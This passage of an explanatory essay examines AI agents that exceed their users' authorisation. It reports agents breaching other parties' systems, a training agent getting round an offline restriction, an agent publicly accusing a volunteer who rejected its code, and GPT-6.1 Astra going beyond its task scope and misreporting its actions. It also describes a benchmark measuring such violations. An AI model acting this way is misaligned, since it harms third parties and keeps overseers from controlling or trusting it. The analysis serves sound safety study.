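An agent can also take on a task that nobody gave it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, describes a case in which a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The paper attributes such failures partly to autonomy, because an agent that makes more decisions alone has more opportunities to exceed its task, and its user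 has fewer chances to step in.

The most serious cases involved other people's systems. In July, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that British researchers had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents on real external systems. The researchers had deliberately set permissive conditions, so in some cases an agent may have been unsure of its limits, and asking might have helped. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian health database while doing research. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that agents also reached a research organisation's private data and altered another party's database.

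Asking the user would not have been enough in these cases. The sales manager can approve a deletion from her own company's records, but she has no right to give an agent access to someone else's. An agent therefore has to recognise actions that its user cannot authorise.

More reports followed in November. The security company NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' apps, without success. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells protection against such behaviour, so it has an interest in publicising it. Employees at Meta complained in more than two dozen internal posts that the company's agent Muse had acted unprompted, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of a Reuters investigation. One employee found that Muse had read a private message in an app they had never given it access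 to. Meta called these isolated incidents and blamed several of them on hallucinations (false statements by the model). Both cases concern permission, though in the first the user had already refused it, so the bot had no need to ask.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found a similar weakness before release. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the scope of its task without checking back, and it did not always disclose accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Inaccurate disclosure makes it harder for a user to discover that the model acted without permission.

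The model had also improved by becoming less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

A grader that scores every unfinished task as a failure could cause both changes, because training would make the agent less likely to give up but also less likely to stop for approval. To discourage only giving up, the developer has to tell the two apart and reward the agent for stopping when it needs approval. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause when it shelved the model.

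In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and used a public chatbot. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Monitoring is less useful when the response is slow, since an agent can delete many customer records in two and a half hours.

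Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company had also better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them.

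These measures limit the damage an agent can do inside OpenAI, but they don't make the agent more likely to ask a customer for approval. The new models also omit obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and OpenAI is still looking into why. If an agent could not read the invoice table and left that out of its Friday report, the manager would have no reason to check the customers who owed money.

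### How much asking helps

Incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 documented cases into 286 test tasks. Each has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there. The software does not block forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal that goes too far, but speaks only when asked.

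The researchers ran four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the result may not hold for week-long jobs.

More capable agents were not reliably better at staying within their limits. Across the 24 combinations of model, harness and effort, the share of tasks completed did not correlate with the share of runs in which agents exceeded their authority. More reasoning made almost no difference, with agents exceeding their authority in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The harness mattered for at least one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third.

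Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for model, harness, effort and type of work. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, since agents may be more likely to ask when the limits of their authority are easier to see.

Even if asking caused the whole difference, consulting the user in every run would have prevented only about a quarter of the violations, by lowering the rate from 19.2% to 14.0%. Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs, and those runs accounted for nearly a quarter of all violations (0.318 × 14.0/19.2 ≈ 23%). In such runs, an agent may have asked for a missing fact, received it and then taken a step that needed permission.

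Users complain both that agents ask too little and that they ask too much. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to find 6,623 accounts on Reddit of agents failing. In 276 of them, an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it had asked needlessly. These counts are poor evidence of how often each problem happens, because people are more likely to write about a deleted database than an unnecessary question. The researchers also found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many people in their survey had experienced it.

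In these results, agents that consulted their users more often tended to stay within their limits, and they could do so without completing fewer tasks. This does not fit a simple conflict between autonomy and asking. But the results do not fit the hope that both will improve together either, because a developer who rewards only completion can easily produce an agent that works longer and stops to ask less often.

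The manager can also rely less on the agent's judgement. Willison recommends running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. She could give the agent the test copy of the database and no password for the live one. It could then merge and delete records all week without asking permission. It would still have to ask her what "clean" means, and someone would have to review the result before applying it to the real customer records.
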